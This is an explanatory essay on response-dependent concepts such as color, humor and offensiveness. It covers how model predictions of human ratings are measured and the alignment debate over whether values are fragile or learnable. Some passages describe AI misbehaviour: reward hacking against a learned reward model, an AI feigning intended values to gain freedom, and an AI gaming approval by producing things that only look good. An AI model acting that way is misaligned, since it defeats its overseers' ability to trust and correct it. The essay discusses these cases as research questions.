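# Machine learning of humor, beauty, disgust and offensiveness, and what it suggests about learning moral concepts

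## Concepts defined by human responses, and how learning them is measured

A response-dependent concept applies to a thing because of how suitable people respond to it in suitable conditions. Color is the textbook case. A tomato is red because of how it looks to people with normal eyesight in decent light. Funny, beautiful, disgusting and offensive seem to work in a similar way, and a long tradition in ethics treats right and wrong as response-dependent too. Machine learning researchers now train models on human ratings of all of these, so one can ask how well a model learns what people find funny, and how that compares with what it learns about color or about right and wrong.

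The comparison bears on a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in ways people intend and would endorse. Some researchers expect a model to learn human values much as it learns other human concepts. Others think values are so intricate that a small error in learning them would ruin the result. Humor, beauty, disgust and offensiveness are useful test cases because people disagree about them more than about color, and because calling a remark offensive or a building beautiful evaluates it, somewhat as calling an act wrong does.

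### The biconditional and its blanks

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Philosophers usually state the idea as a biconditional, a sentence of the form "A if and only if B". Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives one for red, and with the observers written in it runs:

X is red if and only if X would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

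The idea of response-dependence is much older than the term. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that colors and tastes are powers in objects to produce sensations in us, and David Hume later compared virtue and vice to colors and sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* states the modern version as a schema with three blanks: a thing has the property just in case a certain subject would have a certain response to it in certain circumstances. Most ways of filling the blanks are absurd, such as the entry's example of a theory on which the wrong acts are those that J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at before breakfast. The rows below give some plausible ones, though philosophers dispute nearly everything after the first row.

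| X is... | Response | Whose | In what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | it looks red | people with normal color vision | daylight, plain view, attention |
| funny | amusement | people who get the joke | a first hearing, in a receptive mood |
| beautiful | pleasure in looking or listening | anyone, or people who know the art form | unhurried attention, no stake in the object |
| disgusting | revulsion | people neither squeamish nor hardened | contact, or vivid imagining |
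| offensive | taking offense | the people it is about, or bystanders, or everyone | knowing who spoke, to whom and why |
| wrong | blame, or the judgment that it is wrong | people as they are, or idealized people | full information, calm, impartiality |

According to the second row, X is funny if and only if it would amuse people who get the joke, are hearing it for the first time, and are in a receptive mood.

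The blanks are easy to fill for red. Crispin Wright requires a surface that is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in open daylight around noon under summer cloud, and an observer who pays attention, sees normally and has the concept (his account is set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*). None of these conditions mentions getting the color right, which matters because a biconditional is true of almost anything if its conditions are "whatever it takes to judge correctly". Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, gives the example of squares. A thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can tell shapes by sight, in conditions good for telling shapes by sight, yet nobody thinks squareness depends on us. If the conditions are instead specific ones, such as good light and statistically normal observers, the claim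 about squares may still be true, but one has to check. Defenders of response-dependence hold that the claim about red stays true under such conditions, because looking red to such people in such light is what determines that a thing is red. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the same question of direction: do the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or are the acts pious because the gods love them?

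The conditions are harder to state for concepts other than color. Pettit explains how speakers fix them for red. They mean to talk about one common property, so when they disagree, they discount the factors, such as a colored lamp or color blindness, whose absence best helps everyone identify the same property. This works because little disagreement remains once people have discounted a few such factors. It is not clear that it works for jokes. Even after excluding listeners who missed the pun or have just had bad news, two attentive, cheerful people from the same town may disagree about the same joke. The conditions needed to judge something can also change it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chameleon that is red in a dark room and turns green, to match the carpet, when somebody switches on the light needed to judge its color. Rating studies have a similar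 problem, because a person scoring the fortieth joke in a row is hardly in the same condition as somebody who hears one at dinner.

Deciding whose response should count is a worse problem, since the answer can reverse the verdict. A remark may hurt the people it is about and go unnoticed by everyone else in the room. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He noted that this leaves open what sort of attitude valuing is, what kinds of thing can be valued, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence could have failed to hold. Lewis denied that the theory lets values shift with our dispositions, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort".

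That discomfort is greatest with the concept "wrong". Yates discusses a case from Simon Blackburn in which everyone comes to think it permissible to maltreat animals. Blackburn concludes that everyone would have deteriorated and that the cruelty would be no more permissible than before. The biconditional could be tied to actual people as they are now, so that later changes in their responses make no difference, but Peter Railton has objected that this stops us from making sense of certain kinds of moral change. Few people have the same intuition about puns. If everyone permanently stopped laughing at them, it would be natural to say that puns had stopped being funny.

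For moral concepts, even the response is hard to name. The response for red is simply that something looks red, but blame may involve several different feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jesse Prinz's view that breaches of a perceived natural order arouse disgust when other people commit them and shame when we do. Wright would use a judgment instead of a feeling as the response, arguing that someone who lacks the concept of the funny cannot be amused in the relevant sense. This makes the definition circular, since "X is wrong if and only if suitable people would judge X wrong" uses "wrong" on both sides. Yates thinks such circular definitions can still bring out real connections between concepts, but they do not explain wrongness in terms of anything simpler. People who build datasets mostly side with Wright in practice. Their raters, the people who score or label items,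 click "offensive" or type a 4, which records a judgment but not what the rater felt.

A thing can also cause a response that it does not merit. People laugh because they are nervous or because everyone around them is laughing, and a tired audience may not laugh at a good joke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a dispositional view, on which the funny is whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions. Fitting-attitude theorists agree that one cannot explain the funny without mentioning amusement, but add that the amusement has to be correct. Achs and Na'aman say in *The Subtleties of Fit* that a joke is amusing if and only if amusement at it is fitting. A merited response is one that a thing deserves, whether or not people have it. Ratings record the responses that things caused, so a model that learns from ratings learns first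 about those responses.

### Scores and their ceilings

In a typical study, several raters score each item, and researchers test how well a model predicts the mean of those scores, called the average response. They usually measure success by the correlation between the model's scores and the average responses, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if there is no relation of that kind. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's rho uses only their order. Neither depends on the general level of the scores, so adding two points to a model's score for every joke would not change the correlation.

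Pairwise ranking accuracy, a coarser measure, is how often the model ranks the item people preferred above the other item in a pair. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs, since ranking a great photograph above a blurred one is easier than ranking two decent holiday photos.

Agreement is the extent to which raters give the same item the same score. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between raters about the same items and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled randomly among the items. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and it can be negative when they disagree systematically. Any mismatch between labels counts as disagreement, while researchers usually measure disagreement between numerical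 scores by the squared difference. Alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, which is useful when each rater sees only part of the dataset.

Correcting for chance can drastically change how strong agreement appears. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave each item one of two labels, and in one language pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 89 percent of items. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure like alpha, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures are consistent with one label being much more common than the other. If annotators choose one label 92 percent of the time, two people labeling at random at that rate will match on about 85 percent of items, so 89 percent is only a small improvement. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) lists label imbalance and missing data among the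 factors that influence reliability estimates, and recommends that researchers report confidence intervals and analyze patterns of disagreement. This advice clearly applies to offensive language, since in many collections most posts offend hardly anyone.

None of these scores means much until one knows how high a score was possible. The reliability ceiling is the highest correlation with the ratings that any model could reach, given the noise in them, and one can work it out from the Spearman-Brown formula. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters has reliability

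k·r/(1+(k−1)·r)

where reliability means the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of a fresh panel of k raters from the same population.

The formula follows from treating each rating as the sum of a value that all raters share for the item and a personal departure from it, with the ratings scaled to have a variance of 1. Two raters have only the shared value in common, so its variance equals their correlation, r, and the departures have variance 1 − r. Averaging over k raters leaves the shared value unchanged and reduces the variance of the departures to (1 − r)/k. The shared value therefore accounts for r/(r + (1 − r)/k) of the average's variance, which rearranges to the formula. A perfect model of the average response predicts the shared value exactly, so it correlates with the panel's average at the square root of the reliability and with a single rater at the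 square root of r.

If 20 raters score each item and their scores correlate with one another at 0.2, their average has reliability 4/4.8, or 0.83. A perfect model would then correlate at about 0.91 with the average but only about 0.45 with one rater. If the raters correlate at 0.6, those figures rise to about 0.98 and 0.77. The last two columns convert correlations to pairwise ranking accuracy using 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, which assumes that scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

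| Two raters correlate at | Reliability of the 20-rater average | Best correlation with the average | Best correlation with one person | Pairs right, average | Pairs right, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 87% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 94% | 78% |

Averaging hides disagreement. Somebody who saw only the column for the average would take the two sets of raters to be about equally united.

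Real ratings show much the same pattern. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for how much people liked abstract artworks and above 0.98 for how attractive they found faces. (Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of a whole panel's average and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.) Yet two judges correlated on average at only about 0.2 for the artworks and between 0.48 and 0.58 for the faces. By the formula, about 46 judges who correlate at 0.2 are enough to produce an alpha of 0.92. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that Cronbach's alpha treats raters like questions on a test, so it rises as researchers add raters. The beauty ratings in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* show a similar gap. The average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while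 individual participants correlated with each other at about 0.40, and a few people's ratings tended to go in the opposite direction from the rest.

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable. Every pair must correlate equally, all raters must spread their scores equally widely, and one person's deviations from the population average must be independent of another's. These assumptions fail when raters fall into camps with different tastes. Suppose a population is split evenly between two camps, with a correlation of 0.6 between people in the same camp and none between people in different camps. A panel of 20 people all from one camp will have a reliability of 0.97, but a model that predicts their average perfectly will be useless for the other half. A model of the whole population's average would have a correlation of about 0.55 with any one person's scores. If it were also given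 the person's camp, it could reach 0.77.

Individual prediction means predicting one particular person's response rather than the average response. A person's departures from the average are partly noise and partly stable taste, which a model can learn from that person's earlier ratings. In the study of artworks and faces, when people rated the same artworks twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average. By the same reasoning as before, the ceiling for a model of the person is the square root of that, about 0.84, compared with 0.45 for a model that predicts only the average response. (Some of the 0.71 may be memory of the earlier rating, so 0.84 is probably too high.) *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) has a sensible way to score such models. Higashi gives the model a few judgments by somebody absent from its training data and tests how well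 it predicts that person's remaining ones. The comparison is with a baseline that predicts the average response for everybody, so the model gets no credit for predicting what is generally popular.

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the most a model could achieve. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure raters' agreement with their own earlier labels, with each other, and with a classifier. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between raters is approximately an upper bound for the classifier. That may be adequate as a practical guide, but the worked example shows that the true bound for correlations is higher. Two raters correlate at 0.2, but a model that has learned the shared value correlates with each of them at 0.45, because its predictions don't include personal deviations from that value. Such a model can predict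 people's ratings better than a typical person can, without using any information about them as individuals.

### Color as the model case

Models ought to do best on color, and the early results were strong. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models pairs drawn from 14 colors, written as hex codes (the six-character codes that web designers use), and asked how similar the two colors were on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged ten answers per pair. GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map drawn from its answers was recognizably the color wheel. The human color data came from a classic published experiment, so those data may have been in GPT-4's training set. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since GPT-4's answers also correlated at 0.92 with human judgments of musical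 pitch that were too new to be in its training set. The correlation between two halves of the human raters on those pitch judgments was 0.90.

Two sets of color similarity judgments can correlate highly even when individual colors don't match. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, ran a stricter test on 93 colors. They made one table of dissimilarities from people's ratings and another from GPT-4's, removed the color labels, and used an algorithm to find the pairing of colors that best aligned the two tables. The algorithm paired 91.4 percent of colors with themselves for GPT-4 and 11.8 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with about 1 percent by chance. They also tested LAB, a standard coordinate system in which distance is meant to reflect how different two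 colors look. Its correlation with human judgments was nearly as high as GPT-4's (0.71 against 0.77), but only 4.3 percent of colors matched.

That comparison used 426 participants with typical color vision. Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 red-green color-blind participants. These correlated with GPT-4's ratings at 0.67, but the matching rate was no better than chance. GPT-4 had learned the color space of the majority, so the question of whose response counts arises even for red.

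Color naming shows more differences between models and people. Marjieh and colleagues had both choose among 15 names for each of 330 standard color chips. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, while separate samples of English speakers scored 0.73 to 0.75 against one another. Turquoise was the most common choice for 46 chips with GPT-4 and for 15 with people. GPT-4 did reproduce the Russian division of blue into a darker and a lighter basic color, but it assigned 18 chips to the darker one, compared with 29 for Russian speakers.

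Models that are shown the colors have trouble in similar places. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six open models that take images as well as text. On 111 vivid, typical color chips, the models gave the human name 83 to 100 percent of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes dull and in-between shades, the range was 64 to 83 percent. The reference for the full set was a pair of computational models of human naming, so some of the drop may be due to the reference. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, used a reference based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a color can belong partly to several of 86 categories. They compared eleven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and found that all of them recovered the categories about equally well, though only moderately.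 The encoders differed more in how well they captured the gradations. The best ones, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, correlated with the human structure at 0.67, and the best of the others at 0.58.

A model can also give good answers about color while organizing it quite differently inside. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, five of which were trained only on text. For each layer, they compared the distances between color descriptions inside the model with distances in LAB. The match was weak throughout. For ordinary and figurative descriptions, it peaked in the early layers and fell by about 80 percent by the last layer, which produces the model's next word. The peak was three to four times as high for phrases with a basic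 color term, like "bright red", as for phrases like "dull teal". The models still contained usable color information. A simple classifier using an early layer of one of them, Mistral-7B, told warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that these models learn how languages talk about color more than how color looks. That conclusion is open to doubt because they compared the models with LAB, which matched human judgments on 4.3 percent of colors in the stricter test. A model that fits LAB poorly could therefore fit human judgments better. They use the values to compare layers and do not offer them as an absolute measure of how well a model captures perceived color.

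The link between words and colors is looser, because a person has to recall a color or invent an association. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) used a board game with 480 colored cells and a list of 100 words, such as banana, winter and rage. They collected choices from 325 people, excluded the nine who reported color blindness, and gave the same task to 162 vision-language models of the CLIP type, which learn by matching images with captions. A choice failed if it fell outside the region that should hold 95 percent of human choices. When the researchers held out one person's choice at a time and compared it with everyone else's, 11 percent of human choices failed for foods and 20 percent for pop culture. About 5 percent would have failed if the choices had followed a bell-shaped distribution, so even here human responses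 are more scattered than the test assumes.

On some concrete words, the models failed less often than people. SigLIP, one family of models, failed on 3 percent of plants, while people failed on 13 percent. This is expected, since a model that always picks the middle of the range of human answers will seem more typical than most people. Overall, though, most models failed more often than people, and some errors were bizarre, such as choosing green for wheat. The models' most common choice for apple, toad and rage was one particular blue cell, which some models also chose for nonsense strings, so it looks like a default for when the model has no answer. Every family of models failed more often on subjective and pop-culture words, and models trained on carefully filtered data did better than those trained on huge unfiltered collections. CLIP-type models are simpler than the chat assistants of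 2026, so we shouldn't assume that those assistants would make the same errors.

The same study compared each model's five best cells with the whole spread of human choices. Failure rates on this test were mostly between 40 and 70 percent, even among models whose first choice was nearly always acceptable. These models could identify the typical answer but were much worse at predicting the other answers people might give.

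## What different views expect these concepts to show about learning values

A model that calls a turquoise chip blue harms nobody. The dispute in AI alignment is largely about whether a comparable mistake about what people value would also be harmless or might be disastrous. The people in this dispute have mostly argued about morality and human preferences in general, and only a few mention jokes, beauty or insults.

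### Value fragility

Value fragility is the claim that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would lose nearly everything people care about. The usual source is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky is concerned with an AI powerful enough to reshape the future according to whatever goals it has. He expects that future to contain almost nothing of worth unless those goals inherit human morals in detail, including the standards people use to revise their morals.

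Yudkowsky argues from examples of AIs whose values are almost human. An AI that had nearly all our values but lacked our dislike of repetition would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. An AI that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. An AI that valued real discoveries but not anyone's experience of them might fill the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy, though he is unsure whether such an AI is possible. He claims that more than one human value would be fatal to leave out, but not that all of them would be. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value.

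In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that even a very intelligent AI need not find the repetition pointless. They imagine an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It has good reason to explore, so it might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind. Once new kinds bring almost no improvement, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. The AI has made no mistake about the world and knows that a human would be bored, but its goal gives that fact no weight.

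Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the example of an AI that lacks only a preference for novelty. They say they don't find this outcome plausible, because engineers who could load every value except one would almost surely be able to stop the AI before it acted on an unfinished set. They use the example to argue that getting values partly right doesn't make the future partly good. They add that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice. Even an AI with some concern for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

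### Values as concepts a model can learn

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving something out is the wrong kind of error to worry about. Human faces could just as well be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image models that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected faces from the website thispersondoesnotexist.com, and could remember only one visit to the site when a face had gone badly wrong. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept worrying about omissions after the method changed.

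A toy calculation shows how omitting one value can ruin an outcome, while slightly misjudging its importance does little harm. Suppose a good life needs both comfort and novelty, and its value is √(c·n), where c and n are the shares of resources that go to each. The best split is half and half, which gives 0.5. An AI that slightly overrates comfort and splits resources 60 to 40 gets 0.49, which is 98 percent of the best. An AI that leaves out novelty spends everything on comfort and gets 0. In all of Yudkowsky's examples, something essential is missing entirely, whereas Grace expects errors like the 60–40 split. The calculation assumes that the AI has the right concepts of comfort and novelty and is wrong only about how much each matters.

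Grace also doubts that there is a single correct set of values. People would probably still differ in their values after as much reflection as they liked, so human values cover a region. An AI with values inside that region might produce a future no worse for you than one run by some other human. The AI's error should therefore be judged against the size of the region, and she thinks it could be very small by comparison. People seem to learn their values partly from examples too, and developers can give a model more examples than any person gets. She makes a large exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values so that it can gain the freedom to pursue its own, which could be almost anything.

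The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument about language models in 2023. He discussed an old story of Yudkowsky's in which you wish for your mother to be out of a building and the genie throws her out of it. The wish didn't mention that you wanted her alive and unhurt, or anything else you would have insisted on if you had thought of it. Barnett argued that GPT-4 supplies such unstated judgments well. It usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say, and it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. Because it gives its judgments in plain text, developers could use a model like it as an adequate "human value function", which takes a description of any outcome and returns how good it is. Barnett concluded that specifying what is valuable, one part of alignment, had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had expected,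 though he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Others have reached similar conclusions by different routes. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) start from a general theory of meaning and conclude that a language model already grasps the constructions of human society. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith replies more cautiously to the 2025 book that a model's initial training on a vast amount of human material plausibly gives it many human-like concepts, so it may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

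If this view is right, a model trained on enough ratings should learn what people find funny or disgusting much as it learns what faces look like, with many small errors and few large gaps.

### Why accurate prediction may not be enough

Soares's reply to the comparison with faces was "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The website that Grace used shows typical faces. It relies on a pair of networks that learn by competing: a generator produces images, and a discriminator scores how real each one looks. Drawing an image from the generator gives an ordinary face. Searching for the image that the discriminator scores highest is a different task, and people who took Soares's side expected the result to be grotesque, like the pictures one gets by altering a photograph until a network detects as much of some object in it as possible. (One of them admitted to not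 having tried it.)

Whether this matters for values depends on how an AI uses what it has learned. If it imitates the decisions of decent people, it is drawing typical examples, as the generator does. If it searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, it will tend to find plans whose value the model overestimates, because those errors raise the plans' scores. Developers already do something like this search when they train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train another system to raise the reward model's score. This sometimes produces reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in what the developers wanted to measure.

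Defenders of Grace's comparison replied that good image generators don't work by maximizing a score. Newer ones combine a learned model of which images are realistic with a description of what the user wants, and the defenders argued that an AI could make plans the same way. Critics answered that an AI whose plans stay close to the typical could miss the best futures, which would probably look very unusual to us. Humor would raise the same problem, since a system that stays close to jokes people have already told is unlikely to produce anything bizarre but also unlikely to be very funny.

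Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to predict human approval easily, and that the hard part was getting it to pursue what people value. He wrote that good predictions help with that only as much as low-friction ball bearings would help with a perpetual motion machine. Others on his side explained the difference by saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that misunderstands chemistry or psychology makes predictions that fail, but an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can be excellent at astrophysics. One critic answered that training can also bite back against bad preferences, since developers choose which behavior to penalize. That is true when the bad preference shows up in behavior. But an AI that behaves well because it values people's welfare will get the same score as one that behaves well because it expects a reward,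 until they meet a case where the two motives lead to different actions.

For Soares, the difficulty was which concepts are safe to pursue very hard. "What people value" and "what people give a thumbs-up to" agree on nearly all ordinary examples. A developer could not use a set of approved examples to tell them apart, though an AI could do so by building something that looks good to people but isn't. For this reason, Soares didn't think that answering moral dilemmas as well as a human shows that a model has learned the right concept. He thought people's answers to dilemmas contain only a small part of what they would draw on to work out which futures are worth having.

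One reader of the exchange suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly the values that people report when asked, or show in their choices, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to the values people would hold if they knew more, thought longer and were wiser, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. A model can learn reported values from ratings, but nobody can collect ratings of values that people would reach only after much more thinking. The difference matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because they don't want today's values made permanent. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that a civilization locked into the values of 21st-century humans forever sounds dystopian, and ask readers to imagine the same thing having happened thousands of years ago. By that standard, even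 a perfect model of present-day ratings would be a bad guide for an AI in charge of the future.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that anyone has to list all the values, however. They accept that one could in principle build an AI whose goal refers to human preferences indirectly, so that it does what we mean, or what we would mean if we were wiser, but they think this is out of reach with current training methods. In his exchange with Barnett, Soares also warned that a goal based on a model's concept of a careful human would probably turn out worse than one based on an actual careful human, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection would grow into large differences in the conclusions reached.

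Barnett answered most of these objections. He agreed that MIRI had never predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He was writing about a separate problem, how to produce a function that people can inspect and consult, which MIRI's writings still treated as hard in 2017. An AI that understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, he argued, whereas GPT-4 describes them to anyone who asks. One commenter who sided with MIRI thought this was no more helpful than calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Another participant objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while developers could build a language model into the AI's own reasoning.

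On extrapolated values, Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with AIs that carry out limited tasks, such as curing a disease without harmful side effects. Such an AI needs far less than a complete account of what is good, and in 2015 MIRI still described conveying even that much as difficult. Barnett also thought it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, since any ordinary person would make the judgments missing from the wish about the mother. If Soares believed that models would lack some deeper ability, Barnett wanted him to predict something in this area that people can do and that models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained on no text from after 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with an indirect scheme like extrapolated volition by itself, though he called this only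 a tangential test.

Barnett seems right that everyday judgments about good and bad outcomes were easier to capture than MIRI's writings suggested, and models have improved a lot since GPT-4. But this does not answer Soares's point about searching for the highest score. A model can agree with people on every case they would think to ask about and still be badly wrong about the strange cases that a search finds.

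### Whether there is one target

So far both sides have mostly written as though "what people value" were a single thing to be right or wrong about. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, argues that most alignment work makes this assumption and that it is false. Values differ between people and cultures, and one person's values can conflict or change over time. Dataset builders usually hide this variation by treating disagreement between raters as noise and trying to minimize it, and developers hide it by training chat models to maximize average human preference.

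Suppose ten people rate a remark. The three who belong to the group it is about find it offensive and the other seven don't, so the majority label is "not offensive". A model that learns such labels perfectly will agree with the seven and be wrong about the three every time. More data of the same kind will not help, because the labels don't include the minority's answers. An average would include them, as 30 percent offended. But ten people who are each offended by such remarks three times in ten would produce the same figure on average, and an apology to everyone makes more sense in that case.

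One response to this problem is perspectivist modeling, which means training on each rater's own labels instead of a single majority label. Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of building AI that takes people's differing values into account and treats them as legitimate. Sorensen distinguishes three ways a model might do this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, so if asked about a joke, it might explain why some people would laugh and others wince. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective, such as that of a user whose taste it has information about. A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as a given population, calling the joke funny 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of that population would.

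Evidence suggests that much disagreement between raters is more than noise. Sorensen had a language model read some of a rater's judgments and write a short description of the values behind them. Another model then used the description to predict that rater's other judgments. The descriptions preserved more than 70 percent of the useful information in the judgments they were based on. Grouping people by these descriptions also explained their differences better than the most predictive demographic groupings did. Sorensen also found that the usual training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant makes it worse at matching the spread of human answers.

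None of this shows that every side in a disagreement is right. A minority of raters may hold a cruel opinion consistently for years, and a model could learn to predict it very well. Even limiting a model to "reasonable" answers requires a standard for what counts as reasonable, which the ratings do not supply. Sorensen's case for pluralism is therefore partly philosophical. He rejects the assumption that one objective is safe to maximize and favors the view that there are many values that cannot be reduced to a single measure.

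Grace and the pluralists draw nearly opposite conclusions from the fact that people differ. Grace thinks it widens the range of values an AI could acceptably learn and makes a small error more tolerable. Pluralists worry that an AI could have values well within the human range and still impose one group's taste on everyone else. A compromise may not help, just as a medium volume may suit nobody at a party where half the guests want silence and half want loud music.

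### From values to jokes and insults

Yudkowsky and Soares are the only ones in this debate who discuss both beauty and humor directly. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue against the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would value beauty. Mathematicians use their sense of beauty to find new results, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could do the same work by other means and would have no reason to acquire the human feeling. They consider humor an even clearer case. Scientists still argue about why it evolved, and whatever role it played in prehistory was probably very specific and shaped by many accidents. They conclude that an AI that did not start out caring about humor would not come to care about it.

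This argument is about what an AI would value, so a model that predicted every laugh correctly would not refute it. Yudkowsky does count laughter among the things worth preserving. When someone in an early online discussion suggested that humor might be "incorrect" as a value because aliens would be unlikely to share it, he answered that he saw no basis for rejecting laughter while keeping the intuition that morality has to be universal, since both are human intuitions.

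Grace makes a comparison with faces, and Barnett uses ethical questions and everyday instructions as examples. Neither extends the argument to what is funny, beautiful, disgusting or offensive. Sorensen's argument doesn't involve disgust either, but it comes closest to offensiveness, because he studies disagreements among raters, including people who judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe.

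Applying the debate to all four concepts is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe for prediction, since researchers train models on ratings of jokes in much the same way as on ratings of moral scenarios. It is weaker elsewhere. A model might fail at humor because the dataset was small or the joke needed a good delivery, and that failure would be little evidence of whether values are intricate. Success at humor would not show that moral errors do little harm, either, since a bad joke causes only brief embarrassment.

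### What evidence could decide

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book did not bring the sides much closer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they also complain that their critics have no standard argument to respond to. Evidence from humor, beauty, disgust and offensiveness can bear on at least four points.

If values are learnable like other concepts, models with enough ratings should predict each of these concepts with accuracy close to the reliability ceiling, and their mistakes should mostly be small. A model that did well on color but stayed poor at humor despite plentiful data would count against Grace and Barnett's view. Yudkowsky and Soares always expected advanced AI to predict accurately, so high accuracy would not count against theirs.

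Whether people's disagreements are noise or stable differences in taste matters most to pluralists. If departures from the average response are mostly noise, a single target for everyone is a reasonable simplification. If they largely reflect stable taste, a model of the average misses real differences between people, and models fitted to individuals should predict their responses better.

Researchers can also test behavior under optimization. They could start with a model that predicts ratings of jokes well, train a second system to write jokes that raise its score, and show the results to people who had no part in the original ratings. If these people find the top-scoring jokes the funniest, that supports Grace's view and fairly directly answers Soares's demand about faces. If the score keeps climbing while people laugh less, Soares was right that good prediction on ordinary examples is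 not enough. That result alone would not be enough to establish value fragility, the claim that nearly everything of value disappears. Jokes that are only somewhat worse would fit the 60–40 split better.

The step from predicting how people respond to judging what response is merited is the hardest to test, because a rating records only that someone was amused or offended. Studies can still test whether people change their verdicts when they learn more about a remark or hear from the people it was about, and whether a model can predict the later verdict from the earlier one. If it can, reported values and reflective ones are closer together than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, at least over the short periods of reflection that studies can observe. People could still dispute whether the remark deserves the later verdict.

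## Predicting what people find funny

Research on humor in AI often conflates four tasks: distinguishing a joke from an ordinary remark, explaining the pun or reference it depends on, predicting how funny people will rate it, and writing jokes that make people laugh. These abilities are distinct in people too, since most of us can explain a pun that we don't find funny. Prediction is the most direct test of whether a model has learned the concept "funny".

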